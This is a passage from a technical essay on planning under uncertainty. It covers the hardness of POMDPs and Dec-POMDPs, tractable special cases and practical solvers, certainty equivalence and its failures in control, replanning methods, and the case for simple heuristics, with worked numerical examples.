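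Small teams also have many plans to choose from. Suppose each of two agents has three actions and receives one of two possible observations between steps. A four-step plan gives an agent one action for the start, two for the possible first observations, four for the possible sequences of two observations and eight for the sequences of three. That is 15 choices among three actions, so each agent has 3¹⁵ plans and the pair has 3³⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁴. With five steps, the pair has 3⁶², about 4 × 10²⁹. A computer that evaluated a billion joint plans per second would need about 57 hours for four steps and 12 trillion years for five.

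According to Oliehoek and Amato, the two-agent tiger problem and a small version of the office robots are both this size. Good algorithms do not check every policy, so the count measures only naive search. But Oliehoek notes that while a single agent can replace its history with a belief, no equivalent summary is known for a member of a team, and one may not exist.

### Settling for a policy that is nearly optimal

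Designers rarely need the best policy, but a nearly optimal one is also hard to find in general. Lusena and colleagues proved that, unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm for finite POMDPs can guarantee a policy that earns any fixed fraction of the best reward, even a tenth. For Dec-POMDPs, Oliehoek and Amato cite a proof that finding a joint policy whose reward is within a fixed amount of the best is also NEXP-complete.

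Using an MDP to avoid modeling state uncertainty removes one source of intractability but may leave another. An MDP can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but designers usually describe a state by listing variables, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty cans that are each full or empty give over a million combinations, before counting the robots' positions and batteries. Lusena and colleagues proved that when the input is a compact description of this kind, finding even an approximately optimal policy for an MDP is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in EXP.

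### Is it the problem or the model that is hard?

Oliehoek replies that a POMDP only describes the problem of decision making under state uncertainty, which is hard whatever a designer calls it. Complexity results mean that nobody can hope for optimal solutions in the most general cases, but he sees them as a reason to study special cases, approximations and heuristics rather than to pretend that the uncertainty does not exist. He accepts that ignoring it may bring the fastest improvement for now, but warns that doing so may limit progress in the long term.

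In robotics, researchers have proved that planning how to move a point robot through three-dimensional space is PSPACE-hard when both its control and its knowledge of its position are uncertain. If the robot also slides along obstacles it touches, the problem is NEXP-hard. Kurniawati, in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, points out that these results hold whether or not the task is written as a POMDP.

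A simpler model is quicker to solve, but it describes a different problem. If the designer of the office robots writes an MDP, the solution is the best policy for robots that can see every can in the building. Real robots cannot follow that policy because it depends on facts they do not have. The designer has to add a way of guessing those facts, and then still faces the difficulty that the MDP left out, because the robots' performance depends on how well the guesses work.

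However, designers have some choice about which problem to solve. They could fit each can with a transmitter that reports when it is full. This would actually turn much of the POMDP into an MDP, by spending money on hardware instead of computation. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, similarly note that the way a system changes is often fixed, but engineers can often add sensors or buy better ones. Oliehoek's distinction between problem and model is less fair to a designer who changes the task than to one who merely leaves the uncertainty out of the equations.

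A designer can also look for the best policy of a simple kind. Choosing one battery threshold from a hundred candidates requires only a hundred sets of simulations. But restricting the search to simple policies does not always make it easy. Golowich and colleagues note that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. With 20 possible observations and four actions, there are about 10¹² such policies. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that even finding the best policy with a short description is complete for a complexity class between NP and PSPACE.

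The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that the simple rules people are thought to use may each be quick to apply, but finding a set of rules that suits a given environment can itself be intractable. Someone who recommends heuristics because optimal planning is too hard therefore has to explain where the good heuristics come from. Evolution, experience or an engineer may supply them, but the work of finding them still has to be done.

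Oliehoek's warning about long-term progress is harder to test. Kurniawati reports that roboticists once abandoned POMDPs as impractical, at the expense of robustness, and that algorithms developed since the early 2000s have made them usable for many realistic tasks. This fits Oliehoek's warning, since the people who kept working on POMDPs eventually got results, but it does not show that ignoring uncertainty held the others back. Oliehoek himself attributes encouraging progress on larger teams to deep reinforcement learning, in which agents often learn without anyone solving a model.

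### Approximation needs favourable conditions

Worst-case theorems concern a whole class of problems. Lusena and colleagues say that fast algorithms may come close to the best policy on many POMDPs, and that the theorems rule out only a guarantee for every POMDP. A designer therefore needs to know whether the problem at hand is one of the easier ones, and using an approximation does not establish that.

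Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, raise this objection against psychologists who think that the brain reasons with probabilities. Exact probabilistic reasoning is NP-hard in general, and these psychologists usually reply that people only approximate it. Kwisthout and van Rooij answer that most forms of approximation are also intractable in general. They add that an "approximate" explanation of some evidence can mean one that is almost as probable as the best explanation, one that resembles it, or one that is likely to be the best. An algorithm that finds one of these may fail to find the others.

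One example is a method that samples possible values of some unobserved variables, finds the most probable explanation for each sample, and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are two candidate explanations. If one wins in 90% of the possible cases, ten samples are enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence. But with 20 unobserved yes-or-no variables, there are about a million cases, and one explanation might win in only two more cases than the other. Reaching the same confidence would then take over a trillion samples, so it would be much quicker to check all million cases.

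Kwisthout and van Rooij ask anyone who claims that approximation makes a model tractable to define the approximation, identify the features of the problem that keep it manageable, prove that they do, and give evidence that real problems have those features. In their example, sampling works if one explanation is much more probable than the others, each variable has few possible values, and the links between variables are mostly local. They suggest that human beliefs may meet these conditions, but their evidence is indirect.

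The same test is useful for POMDPs. Golowich and colleagues noticed that one of the classic hardness proofs uses problems in which the agent observes nothing at all, and asked what happens if observations are informative. Let b and b′ be two beliefs, and let Ob and Ob′ be the probabilities of each observation under them. They call a POMDP γ-observable if, at every step and for every pair of beliefs,

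‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Beliefs that differ a lot must therefore lead the agent to expect noticeably different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half the time, and a random state otherwise, satisfies the condition with γ = ½.

Under this condition, an agent gradually recovers from a wrong starting belief. If it starts by treating all S states as equally likely, the expected error after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗS. With γ = ½, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 107 steps if there are 100 states, and after about 178 if there are 10,000. The agent can therefore ignore its distant past and still act almost optimally.

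The resulting algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time, which grows like n raised to a power of about log n. For n = 1,000, this might mean 10³⁰ operations, compared with 10³⁰¹ for an exponential algorithm. Golowich and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists even for these POMDPs, assuming a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. The theorem shows which POMDPs are easier but does not provide a practical planner. Even with two actions and 100 observations, an agent has about 10²⁴⁶ possible histories of 107 steps.

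The evidence that real problems are γ-observable is also thin. The condition requires at least as many possible observations as states, and every step must be informative whatever the agent does. In the tiger problem, the agent has to give up reward to listen, and it learns nothing about the tiger's position if it waits. The condition rules out this choice between acting and gathering information. Golowich and colleagues proved that planning remains hard under the weaker assumption that the agent can tell any two individual states apart.

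Dobson and colleagues replaced γ-observability with a condition that more problems satisfy. They call a POMDP ρ-decodable if someone who sees only the current observation can guess the state correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The two rooms that look alike are not γ-observable for any positive γ, but they are ½-decodable, because a coin flip picks the right room half the time. More generally, if each observation could come from at most m states, the POMDP is 1/m-decodable.

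The algorithm relies on a run of guesses being very unlikely to be all wrong. With ρ = 0.2, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the last 31 guesses is right. If the agent knew which one, it could forget everything before it. Since it doesn't, it keeps a probability for each possibility, and this summary is small enough for planning in quasipolynomial time. A designer can compute the best possible ρ in polynomial time, whereas computing γ is NP-hard.

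This makes the condition easy to check, and the office robots fall far short of it. If there are 20 cans and a robot can read only the one beside it, each reading leaves 2¹⁹ possible combinations of the others, so the guaranteed chance of guessing the whole state is about one in half a million. The building might be manageable for another reason. For example, the cans might fill independently, so that a robot can track each one separately. But the designer would have to prove that too.

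Under two other conditions, algorithms can solve problems that are otherwise undecidable, though still far from quickly. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, consider agents that have some chance of learning the exact state at every step. For these agents, an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a goal. Fijalkow and colleagues found an algorithm for POMDPs in which, once an agent knows the state, it can always keep track of it. These POMDPs include the tiger problem if the game ends when a door opens, since the tiger does not move while the agent listens.

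### How solvers cope

Practical solvers mostly avoid these worst cases by ignoring beliefs that the agent is unlikely to hold. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, explain the idea using the tiger problem. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, the agent's actions in a one-step game have these expected rewards:

- open the right-hand door: 110p − 100
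- open the left-hand door: 10 − 110p
- listen: −1

Each is a straight line when plotted against p, and the best action at any belief is the one whose line is highest there. In a longer game there is a line for every plan. An exact solver builds the plans for t steps by combining each first action with a shorter plan for each possible observation:

number of plans for t steps = |A| × (number of plans for t − 1 steps)^|Ω|

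In a partially observable Markov decision process with three actions and two observations, there are 3 possible plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and 14,348,907 for four. The solver can discard every plan that is not the best under any belief about the current state, but often too many remain. Lauri and colleagues consider exact methods suitable for problems with up to a few dozen states.

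A point-based solver chooses a limited set of beliefs and keeps only the best line at each, so there are never more lines than chosen beliefs. This works well if the agent visits only a small part of the belief space. In the tiger problem, an agent that follows the best policy only ever holds five beliefs, in which the probability that the tiger is on the left is about 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 or 0.97. Kurniawati calls these methods a breakthrough. At the time, most test problems had fewer than 30 states and the best algorithms took many hours to solve them, while the new approach found good policies for a problem with 870 states.

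An online solver plans only for the agent's current belief. It simulates possible futures from that belief, takes the action that looks best, observes the result and plans again. It needs a simulator rather than a full table of probabilities. In 2010, Silver and Veness used this approach to play a version of the game Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states, too many to list. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Battleship is easier than its size suggests because the ships do not move and every shot gives the player information.

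More recent work tries to supply the missing guarantees. Indelman's lecture *Towards Scalable Online Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) describes his group's research on planners that solve a simplified problem and calculate how far its answer could be from the original's. Suppose a quick calculation shows that listening is worth between 3 and 5 points and waiting between 0 and 2. The planner can then choose to listen without working out either value exactly. If the ranges overlap, it refines them. In one set of experiments, this approach made planning 20% to 50% faster with no loss of performance.

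A speedup of that size does little to offset exponential growth. If a robot has to recognise ten objects that could each be one of five things, it faces nearly 10 million combinations, and an eleventh object multiplies that number by five. The guarantees are more important than the speed. Earlier sampling planners had only probabilistic guarantees, but Indelman reports bounds that a planner can compute while it runs and that hold with certainty when states, actions and observations are discrete.

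These bounds are compatible with the theorems of Lusena and colleagues, which rule out a fast algorithm that is guaranteed to do well on every POMDP. A designer can still check afterwards how well an algorithm did on a particular one. In an example from Oliehoek, a heuristic with no guarantee found a joint policy for 50 agents sharing a communication channel, and a separately calculated upper bound on the expected reward of any policy showed that this one was essentially optimal. On other problems, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the upper bound can remain wide, and the accuracy of both figures depends on the accuracy of the model.

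Such upper limits often come from deliberately ignoring uncertainty. QMDP scores assume that the agent is about to learn the state. Such an agent can always do at least as well as one that stays uncertain, so the scores are never too low. In the three-step tiger game of Lim and colleagues, an agent that follows these scores waits when it should not, but their upper limit of 8.5 points is still correct. The best policy earns 4.65. A designer with only the simpler model could not tell that 8.5 was out of reach.

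## The case for planning on a single best estimate

A designer can avoid most of this computation by using certainty equivalence, which means choosing actions as if the best estimate of each unknown quantity were its true value. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) calls this the simplest and most widely used policy for controlling systems with hidden quantities. The economists Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) proved that in one class of problems, an agent following this policy chooses exactly the right actions, even though the agent ignores uncertainty in much the way Oliehoek warns against.

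### Why the noise can drop out

Suppose a heating controller tries to keep a room at a set temperature, and the room is now x degrees too warm. The controller makes an adjustment u, and the weather adds a random disturbance w with mean zero and variance σ². The next error is x + u + w. The cost is the square of that error plus a charge for the adjustment:

(x + u + w)² + ru²

When we expand the square, the term 2(x + u)w averages to zero and the term w² averages to σ². The expected cost is therefore

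(x + u)² + σ² + ru²

The variance adds the same amount whatever the controller does, so it cannot affect the choice. Setting the derivative 2(x + u) + 2ru to zero gives

u = −x ÷ (1 + r)

A controller designed as if there were no weather would make the same adjustment. With x = 10 and r = 1, it would choose −5, which is the right action, even though it would predict a cost of 50 when the true average is 50 + σ².

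The argument extends to longer plans. The lowest expected cost from x is rx² ÷ (1 + r) + σ², which is again a multiple of x² plus a constant, so the controller faces the same kind of problem at each earlier step. This argument can fail when the controls have limits. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves that certainty equivalence remains optimal for a single step with such limits, but for longer plans the result extends only to some starting states.

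Uncertainty about the state doesn't change the best adjustment either. If the controller has only an estimate x̂ of the error, with variance P, the expected cost gains a constant P and the best adjustment is −x̂ ÷ (1 + r). Engineers can then design the estimator and the controller separately, a result called the separation principle. The principle requires linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and noise that adds to the state and the measurements. The controller's actions must also not affect the accuracy of future estimates. The standard problem that meets these conditions, with normally distributed noise, is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem.

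But the estimator still needs a model of the noise. Suppose the controller predicts an error of 10 degrees, with variance 4, and a thermometer then measures it as 6. If the measurement's variance is 1, the best estimate is 6.8, but if it is 16, the best estimate is 9.2. With r = 1, the adjustment is −3.4 in the first case and −4.6 in the second. So even here the probabilities affect what the controller does, and it can ignore them only after it has computed the estimate.

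### Lopsided costs and uncertain effects

A quadratic cost penalizes being five degrees too warm as much as being five degrees too cold. Many costs are asymmetric. Suppose a seller buys items for 2 each and sells them for 10 each, and unsold stock is worthless. Demand will be either 50 or 150, with equal probability.

| Order | Profit if demand is 50 | Profit if demand is 150 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
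| 50 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | 300 | 800 | 550 |
| 150 | 200 | 1,200 | 700 |

A seller buys items for 2 each and sells them for 10, and demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150. A seller who plans on the mean demand of 100 orders 100 items and expects a profit of 800, but earns only 550 on average. Ordering 150 earns 700 on average, because each item beyond the fiftieth has an even chance of selling and so brings in 5 on average but costs 2. If the purchase price rose to 6, those extra items would lose money on average, and the best order would be 50. Ordering the mean is wrong at either price, and the seller has to consider how demand varies to find the right order.

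Certainty equivalence can also fail with a quadratic cost, if the agent is unsure how strongly its actions work. Let the next error in the heating problem be x + bu + w, where b is random with mean 1 and variance s², drawn afresh at each step. The expected cost now includes s²u², which the controller can reduce by acting less. The best adjustment becomes

u = −x ÷ (1 + r + s²)

If adjustments are free (r = 0), x = 10 and s² = 1, the certainty-equivalent adjustment of −10 has an expected cost of 100 and the best adjustment, −5, has an expected cost of 50, both before adding σ². In general, the first cost is 1 + s² times the second, so the ratio has no upper limit.

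### Fitting a model and trusting it

A designer usually has to estimate from data how a system responds. Certainty equivalence means fitting a model and designing the controller as if the model were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analysed this for linear systems with quadratic costs. If the fitted model is within ε of the true one, and ε is small enough, the loss is at most a constant times ε². Dean and colleagues had earlier designed a controller that explicitly allowed for the error, and their bound on the loss was proportional to ε. Since ε is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, a hundred times as much data reduces the first bound by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10.

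The square appears because the loss curve is flat at its lowest point, so a slightly wrong action adds very little loss. Suppose the true effect of an adjustment is b = 1, adjusting adds no loss of its own, and x = 10. A controller that estimates b as 1.1 adjusts by −9.09, which leaves an error of 0.91 and an extra loss of 0.83. With an estimate of 1.01, the extra loss is 0.0098, so reducing the estimation error by a factor of 10 reduces the loss by a factor of 84.

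A bad estimate can make the error grow. If the controller estimates b as 0.4 when it is really 1, it adjusts by −25 and turns an error of 10 into one of −15. The next error is 22.5, and the swings keep getting larger. A more cautious designer who knew only that b lay between 0.4 and 1.2 could divide the error by 0.8 instead of by the estimate. This would at least halve the error at every step for any b in that range. But when b = 1, it would turn an error of 10 into one of −2.5, which is much larger than the error a good estimate would leave.

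Mania and colleagues find the same trade-off in general. To guarantee stability, they need the model error ε to be much smaller for the certainty-equivalent controller than for the robust one. They conclude that robustness is important when the model is moderately uncertain, and Dean's experiments showed the same pattern. A designer with plenty of data can therefore justify trusting the fitted model, but needs some idea of its error to know whether the data are sufficient.

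### A controller with no safety margin

How small the error must be depends on the system, and no single margin is safe for all systems. By 1978, engineers had proved that a linear-quadratic controller with access to the full state has a generous margin. It keeps the system stable even if the motor or heater it controls has only a little more than half the strength assumed in the model. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there is no such guarantee when the controller relies on an estimator.

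Doyle proved this with a system that has two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. Let m be the actuator's real strength divided by its strength in the model. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1 ÷ [(2 + √(4 + k)) × (2 + √(4 + v))]

Here k is the weight on state errors in the cost function, and v is the intensity of the disturbance. If both are 60, the two factors are each 10, and an actuator more than 1% stronger than modelled makes the system unstable. If both are 9,996, the limit is below 0.01%. Even when both are close to zero, it is only 6.25%.

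This is compatible with the results of Mania and colleagues, whose guarantee also covers controllers with an estimator. Every system has some margin within which errors are harmless, but Doyle showed that no minimum margin holds for all systems.

Doyle's example is a problem for POMDP planning as well as for certainty equivalence. The controller is optimal for the system and the noise in its model, so a designer who solved the corresponding POMDP perfectly would get the same controller and the same fragility. It accounts for outcome uncertainty and state uncertainty but not for model uncertainty. Oliehoek's advice to represent uncertainty would have helped only if the designer had also represented doubt about the actuator. Doyle suggested the simpler remedy of adding fictitious noise when designing the estimator. The controller would then no longer be optimal for the noise the designer believes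 in, but it might tolerate more errors in the rest of the model.

### When actions affect what the agent learns

So far the designer has had a fixed set of data, but an agent that learns while it acts also influences the data it gets. Suppose the next state is ax + bu and the agent always chooses u = −0.5x. The state then halves at each step whether a = 1 and b = 1 or a = 1.5 and b = 2. The agent can't tell these two systems apart while it follows this rule, even though they have different best controllers.

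Adding random noise to the actions solves the problem, and in linear-quadratic control no method can do much better. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, studied an agent that repeatedly refits its model, acts on the latest estimate and adds some noise. Its regret, measured against the best linear controller for the true system, grows like √T, where T is the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. They proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate. An earlier method based on Dean's robust controller had a bound that grew like T^(2/3). For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

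The agent explores by adding random noise to its actions instead of calculating the value of information. In a linear system, small random pushes in every direction are enough to reveal how the system responds to large ones. This is not true of most reinforcement learning problems. If an agent must make ten correct left-or-right turns in a row to find a reward in a maze, random turns succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts, and each extra turn doubles the number of attempts needed. Simchowitz and Foster note that in general problems with discrete states, naive exploration can take exponentially long.

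Without added noise, a certainty-equivalent agent can fail to learn. Wang and colleagues study a model in which an agent chooses a setting u and observes gu plus noise, where g is unknown. In one version of the task, the setting should match g, and the loss is (u − g)². Suppose the agent's belief about g has mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation noise also has variance 1. A certainty-equivalent agent chooses its best estimate, 0, and observes only noise. Its estimate does not change, so it chooses 0 at every step, and its expected loss over 100 steps is 100. If it chose u = 1 just once, its expected loss for that step would be 2, but the observation would halve the variance of its belief. Its expected loss would then be at most 0.5 per step, for a total of at most 51.5.

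An action can both change a system and help the controller learn about it, which control theorists call the dual effect. Bar-Shalom and Tse proved in 1974 that, for a certain class of problems, certainty equivalence is optimal if actions do not affect the distribution of the estimation error. They also thought this condition was necessary, but Derpich and Yüksel later found a mistake in the argument and a counterexample.

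Wang and colleagues found another way the condition can be too strict. An informative observation reduces the variance P of the agent's belief, but it also moves the mean m by an unpredictable amount. If future costs are proportional to m² + P, the average rise in m² exactly cancels the fall in P, so the agent has no reason to seek information even though its actions would supply it. In their model, the cost functions with this property are exactly the solutions of a heat equation. The result covers one decision at a time, so an engineer would have to check the condition at every step to be sure a whole plan was optimal.

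How much an agent can lose is the subject of Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*. They consider a linear system with one state variable, whose sensor gives a signal proportional to the state multiplied by the action. A certainty-equivalent controller acts only slightly when it thinks the state is near zero, and so sees almost nothing. When its estimate is small, the average squared estimate changes at each step by a factor of about

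D² + q

where D is the factor by which the controller shrinks a state it can see, and q measures how much it learns from its own actions. If this sum is below 1, the estimate tends to fade towards zero and the controller becomes nearly blind.

When q is large enough, the certainty-equivalent controller's advantage over a fixed plan that ignores all observations grows in proportion to the number of steps. When q is small enough, no policy beats the fixed plan by more than a bounded amount. For a range of q in between, a policy that occasionally acts just to get a clear reading gains an amount proportional to the number of steps, while the certainty-equivalent controller gains only a bounded amount, so the loss from certainty equivalence grows for as long as the system runs. In the standard LQG problem, by contrast, certainty equivalence captures the whole benefit of observing the system.

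Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, derived a bound on the loss from planning on a single estimate that applies well beyond linear systems. The designer finds the best policy for an agent that sees the state, and the agent applies this policy to its estimate of the state. For one decision, the loss is at most 2Lη, where η is the largest expected estimation error after any history, and L is the most that the cost can change per unit of error. If an error of one degree changes heating costs by at most 2 points, and the expected estimation error never exceeds 0.1 degrees, the loss is at most 0.4 points. For longer plans, the bound adds similar terms for every later step, so the system's response to its state must also be smooth.

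The bound is useless in the tiger problem. If we count a wrong guess about the tiger's side as an error of 1, that error changes the reward for opening a given door by 110 points. After two conflicting sounds the expected error is 0.5, so the bound is 110 points, the whole difference between finding the reward and finding the tiger. Bozkurt and colleagues also point out that a certainty-equivalent agent never gives up reward for an action whose only benefit is to reveal the state. The same is true of QMDP.

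### Replanning after every surprise

Engineers rarely carry out the whole of a plan based on estimates. In model predictive control, the controller plans several steps ahead as if its forecasts were correct, takes the first action, measures the result and plans again. The plan ignores uncertainty, but frequent correction stops most errors from building up. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) proves a version of this claim for a class of nonlinear systems whose parameters the controller estimates as it goes. The quantity that the controller minimises when planning shrinks by a constant factor at each step, apart from an amount that depends on the prediction errors and the changes in its estimates. Small disturbances and modelling errors therefore have a limited effect.

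Replanning has also done well on problems very different from steering a system towards a target. In 2004, the first international competition for probabilistic planning set tasks such as stacking blocks that a robot might drop, or delivering boxes with trucks that might drive to the wrong city. The organisers gave every planner the exact probabilities. Most entries modelled the tasks as MDPs, but the winner, FF-Replan, kept only the most likely effect of each action. It passed the simplified task to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, and planned again from the new state whenever something unexpected happened.

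*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the program and tests a second version that keeps every possible effect but lets the planner choose which one will happen, which amounts to assuming good luck every time. The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts on some of the 2004 tasks.

| Task | Most likely effect only | Planner chooses the effect | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
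| Delivering boxes, largest version | 30 | 30 | 30 with human advice, 0 without |
| Travel in which each action rarely completes | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving with a risk of a flat tyre | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with a risky shortcut | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Stacking blocks that may explode | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The first version fails completely at the travel task because success is never the most likely effect of an action, so its simplified model contains no way to reach the goal. In the driving task, only one of the two routes has spare tyres, and a car with a flat tyre and no spare is permanently stuck. A planner that ignores flat tyres has no basis for choosing the route with spares.

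The exploding blocks results are more awkward for advocates of probabilistic models. Both versions usually failed, but the planners that reasoned about the explosions never succeeded. A fast planner often did better than one with a correct model that it could not solve in time. On the tasks from the 2006 competition, the second version reached the goal in 77% of attempts on average, compared with 54% for the official winner, although Yoon and colleagues ran that version only as an unofficial comparison.

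They attributed FF-Replan's success partly to competition tasks that did not make full use of the difficulties that chance can create. The exploding-blocks tasks of 2006, for example, were much easier than those of 2004 to solve without considering explosions. FF-Replan could also be inefficient. In the ordinary block-stacking tasks of 2006, it averaged 73 actions when it succeeded, while another planner succeeded every time with about 37. A prototype version brought some of the discarded uncertainty back into the decision by simulating several possible futures for each action before choosing one, and it did significantly better on the exploding blocks.

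Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, identified the problems that a replanner is bound to handle badly. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) explains their conditions informally. There must be more than one way to reach the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it takes. There must also be a dead end, a state from which the agent can never reach the goal, and the agent must be able to make that state less likely by choosing differently while still having a chance of success. A dropped block is not a dead end, since the robot can pick it up again. The robot's shortcut past an open stairwell meets all the conditions if a fall would destroy the robot.

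Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Passers-by will certainly put the ladder back if asked. Climbing down without it is quicker but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely effect of each action will choose to climb, and so will one that picks the shortest path assuming every outcome is favorable.

A third kind of replanner gives each effect a length of −log p, where p is its probability, and looks for the shortest path, which is the single most probable way to reach the goal. Climbing down has a length of about 0.51 and asking for help has a length of 0, so this planner chooses to ask for help. But it still evaluates each action by only one path. Suppose one action can reach the goal in three different ways, each with a probability of 0.3, and another in only one way, with a probability of 0.5. The planner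 chooses the second action, although the first succeeds 90% of the time.

Replanning therefore works best where the agent can undo its mistakes. To judge whether it can, a designer has to know whether there are dead ends, but may not need to know exactly how likely they are.

### Tuning the estimate

The seller could also keep the single forecast and tune the plan in a simulator, as Powell and Ghadimi recommend. The order would be θ times the forecast of 100 items, and simulated demand would be either 50 or 150. The best value of θ is 1.5, which recovers the full average profit of 700.

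Powell and Ghadimi's main test was a simulated energy system with a wind farm, a battery, varying demand for power and a connection to a grid with fluctuating prices. A new forecast of wind and demand arrives every hour. The planner treats the forecasts as correct, except that it multiplies each one by a factor that depends on how many hours ahead the forecast is for. Powell and Ghadimi tuned these factors in the simulator, starting from several sets of initial values. Most of the tuned versions performed 20% to 50% better than the same planner with every factor set to 1, and took no longer to compute each decision.

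This shows that planning on the raw forecasts worked poorly, and that a simple correction recovers much of the loss. It does not show how close the tuned policy comes to the best one, because the comparison was only with the untuned planner. Powell and Ghadimi reply that no practical alternative could guarantee a better result. Methods that plan on several scenarios ignore how forecasts change from hour to hour, and methods that estimate the value of future states cannot handle so many forecasts at once. They prefer an approximate policy tested against realistic uncertainty to an exact solution of a simplified model. *Modeling uncertainty* presents this as the preference of most people with real applications.

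A route planner, for example, could make this adjustment by replacing each road's average travel time with a high percentile. If one road always takes 30 minutes, and another takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 90 minutes on the tenth, the second has the lower average, 27 minutes. But a planner that uses the 95th percentile compares 30 with 90 and chooses the first. The designer still has to decide which percentile suits a driver with a plane to catch. Powell and Ghadimi also include a well-known rule for choosing among options of unknown quality, which adds θ times each estimate's standard deviation to the estimate. An agent that follows this rule represents its uncertainty as it acts, so some tuned policies use explicit models of uncertainty.

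*Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) treats even the planner's model of the world as tunable. Fixing that model at the best estimate leaves fewer parameters to tune and saves computation, but it rules out adjustments that could improve performance. The most accurate model does not necessarily produce the best actions. For example, a seller who plans on a demand of 150 earns more than one who plans on 100, despite having a worse forecast.

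Suppose the seller has tuned θ to 1.5, but demand turns out to be 80 or 120 instead of 50 or 150. The forecast of 100 is still correct on average, but tuning to the wrong spread now gains the seller nothing, because an order of 150 earns 700, the same as an order of 100. An order of 120 would earn 760. Powell and Ghadimi acknowledge that many designers have no simulator they trust, and that finding good parameter values is difficult even with one.

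The designer must also know in advance what kind of adjustment to make. The agent that has to match an unknown g starts with an estimate of 0. Multiplying that estimate by any θ still gives 0, so tuning θ would never make the agent explore. If the designer let the first setting differ from the estimate by an adjustable amount, tuning that amount in a simulator with a different hidden g in each run would quickly show that exploring improves the results.

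## The case for simple rules

A planner that works from best estimates needs data to estimate every quantity in its plan. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that when data are scarce, it can be better to leave some quantities out. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) study heuristics, which they define as quick ways of deciding that ignore some of the available information.

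Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that, past a certain point, extra information or computation makes judgements less accurate, even if it takes no effort. They call this a less-is-more effect. Their claim is stronger than the usual defence of heuristics, which is that they save effort in return for some loss of accuracy. If they are right, a designer with unlimited computing power might still prefer a simple rule, and the case against full models would not depend on their being intractable.

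One example of a simple rule is how a fielder runs to catch a high ball. Predicting where the ball will land would require knowing its speed, angle and spin, as well as the wind. Experiments show that players fix their eyes on the ball and adjust their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant, which brings them to the right place. They don't need to estimate the wind, because when a gust changes the angle, they adjust their speed to correct it.

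### One good reason

Most of the evidence comes from a simpler task, guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two houses sold for more. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each house and picks the one with more. Take-the-best ranks the cues by validity, which is how often a cue picks the right house when it distinguishes between the two. It goes down the list to the first cue that favours one house, picks that house and ignores the remaining cues. Suppose living space is the most valid cue. If house A is larger but house B has more bedrooms, fireplaces and garage spaces, take-the-best picks A and tallying picks B.

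The standard alternative is multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue from the data and allows for overlap between cues. In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the three methods on 20 datasets. Regression fitted the training data better, but on average both heuristics were more accurate on new cases. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per guess, while the other methods used 7.7. Before presenting such results, Gigerenzer's group asked their audiences to predict them. Experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody expected it to do better.

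These tests counted every wrong guess equally, so they measure how often each method is right, not how well it avoids large losses. A method can be right often and still risk a large loss, like the planner that took the shortcut past the open stairwell and was right 99 times in 100.

### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians explain less-is-more effects by splitting a method's expected squared error into three parts:

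expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average prediction over all the samples of data it might have received. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict.

Suppose one office bin receives an average of 10 kilograms of rubbish a day and another receives 12, both with a day-to-day standard deviation of 6 kilograms. A robot has to predict tomorrow's amount for each bin. It can use the average of that bin's own records or a single average of the records from both.

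| Days of records | Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Own average | 0 | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| 4 | Shared average | 1 | 4.5 | 36 | 41.5 |
| 36 | Own average | 0 | 1 | 36 | 37 |
| 36 | Shared average | 1 | 0.5 | 36 | 37.5 |

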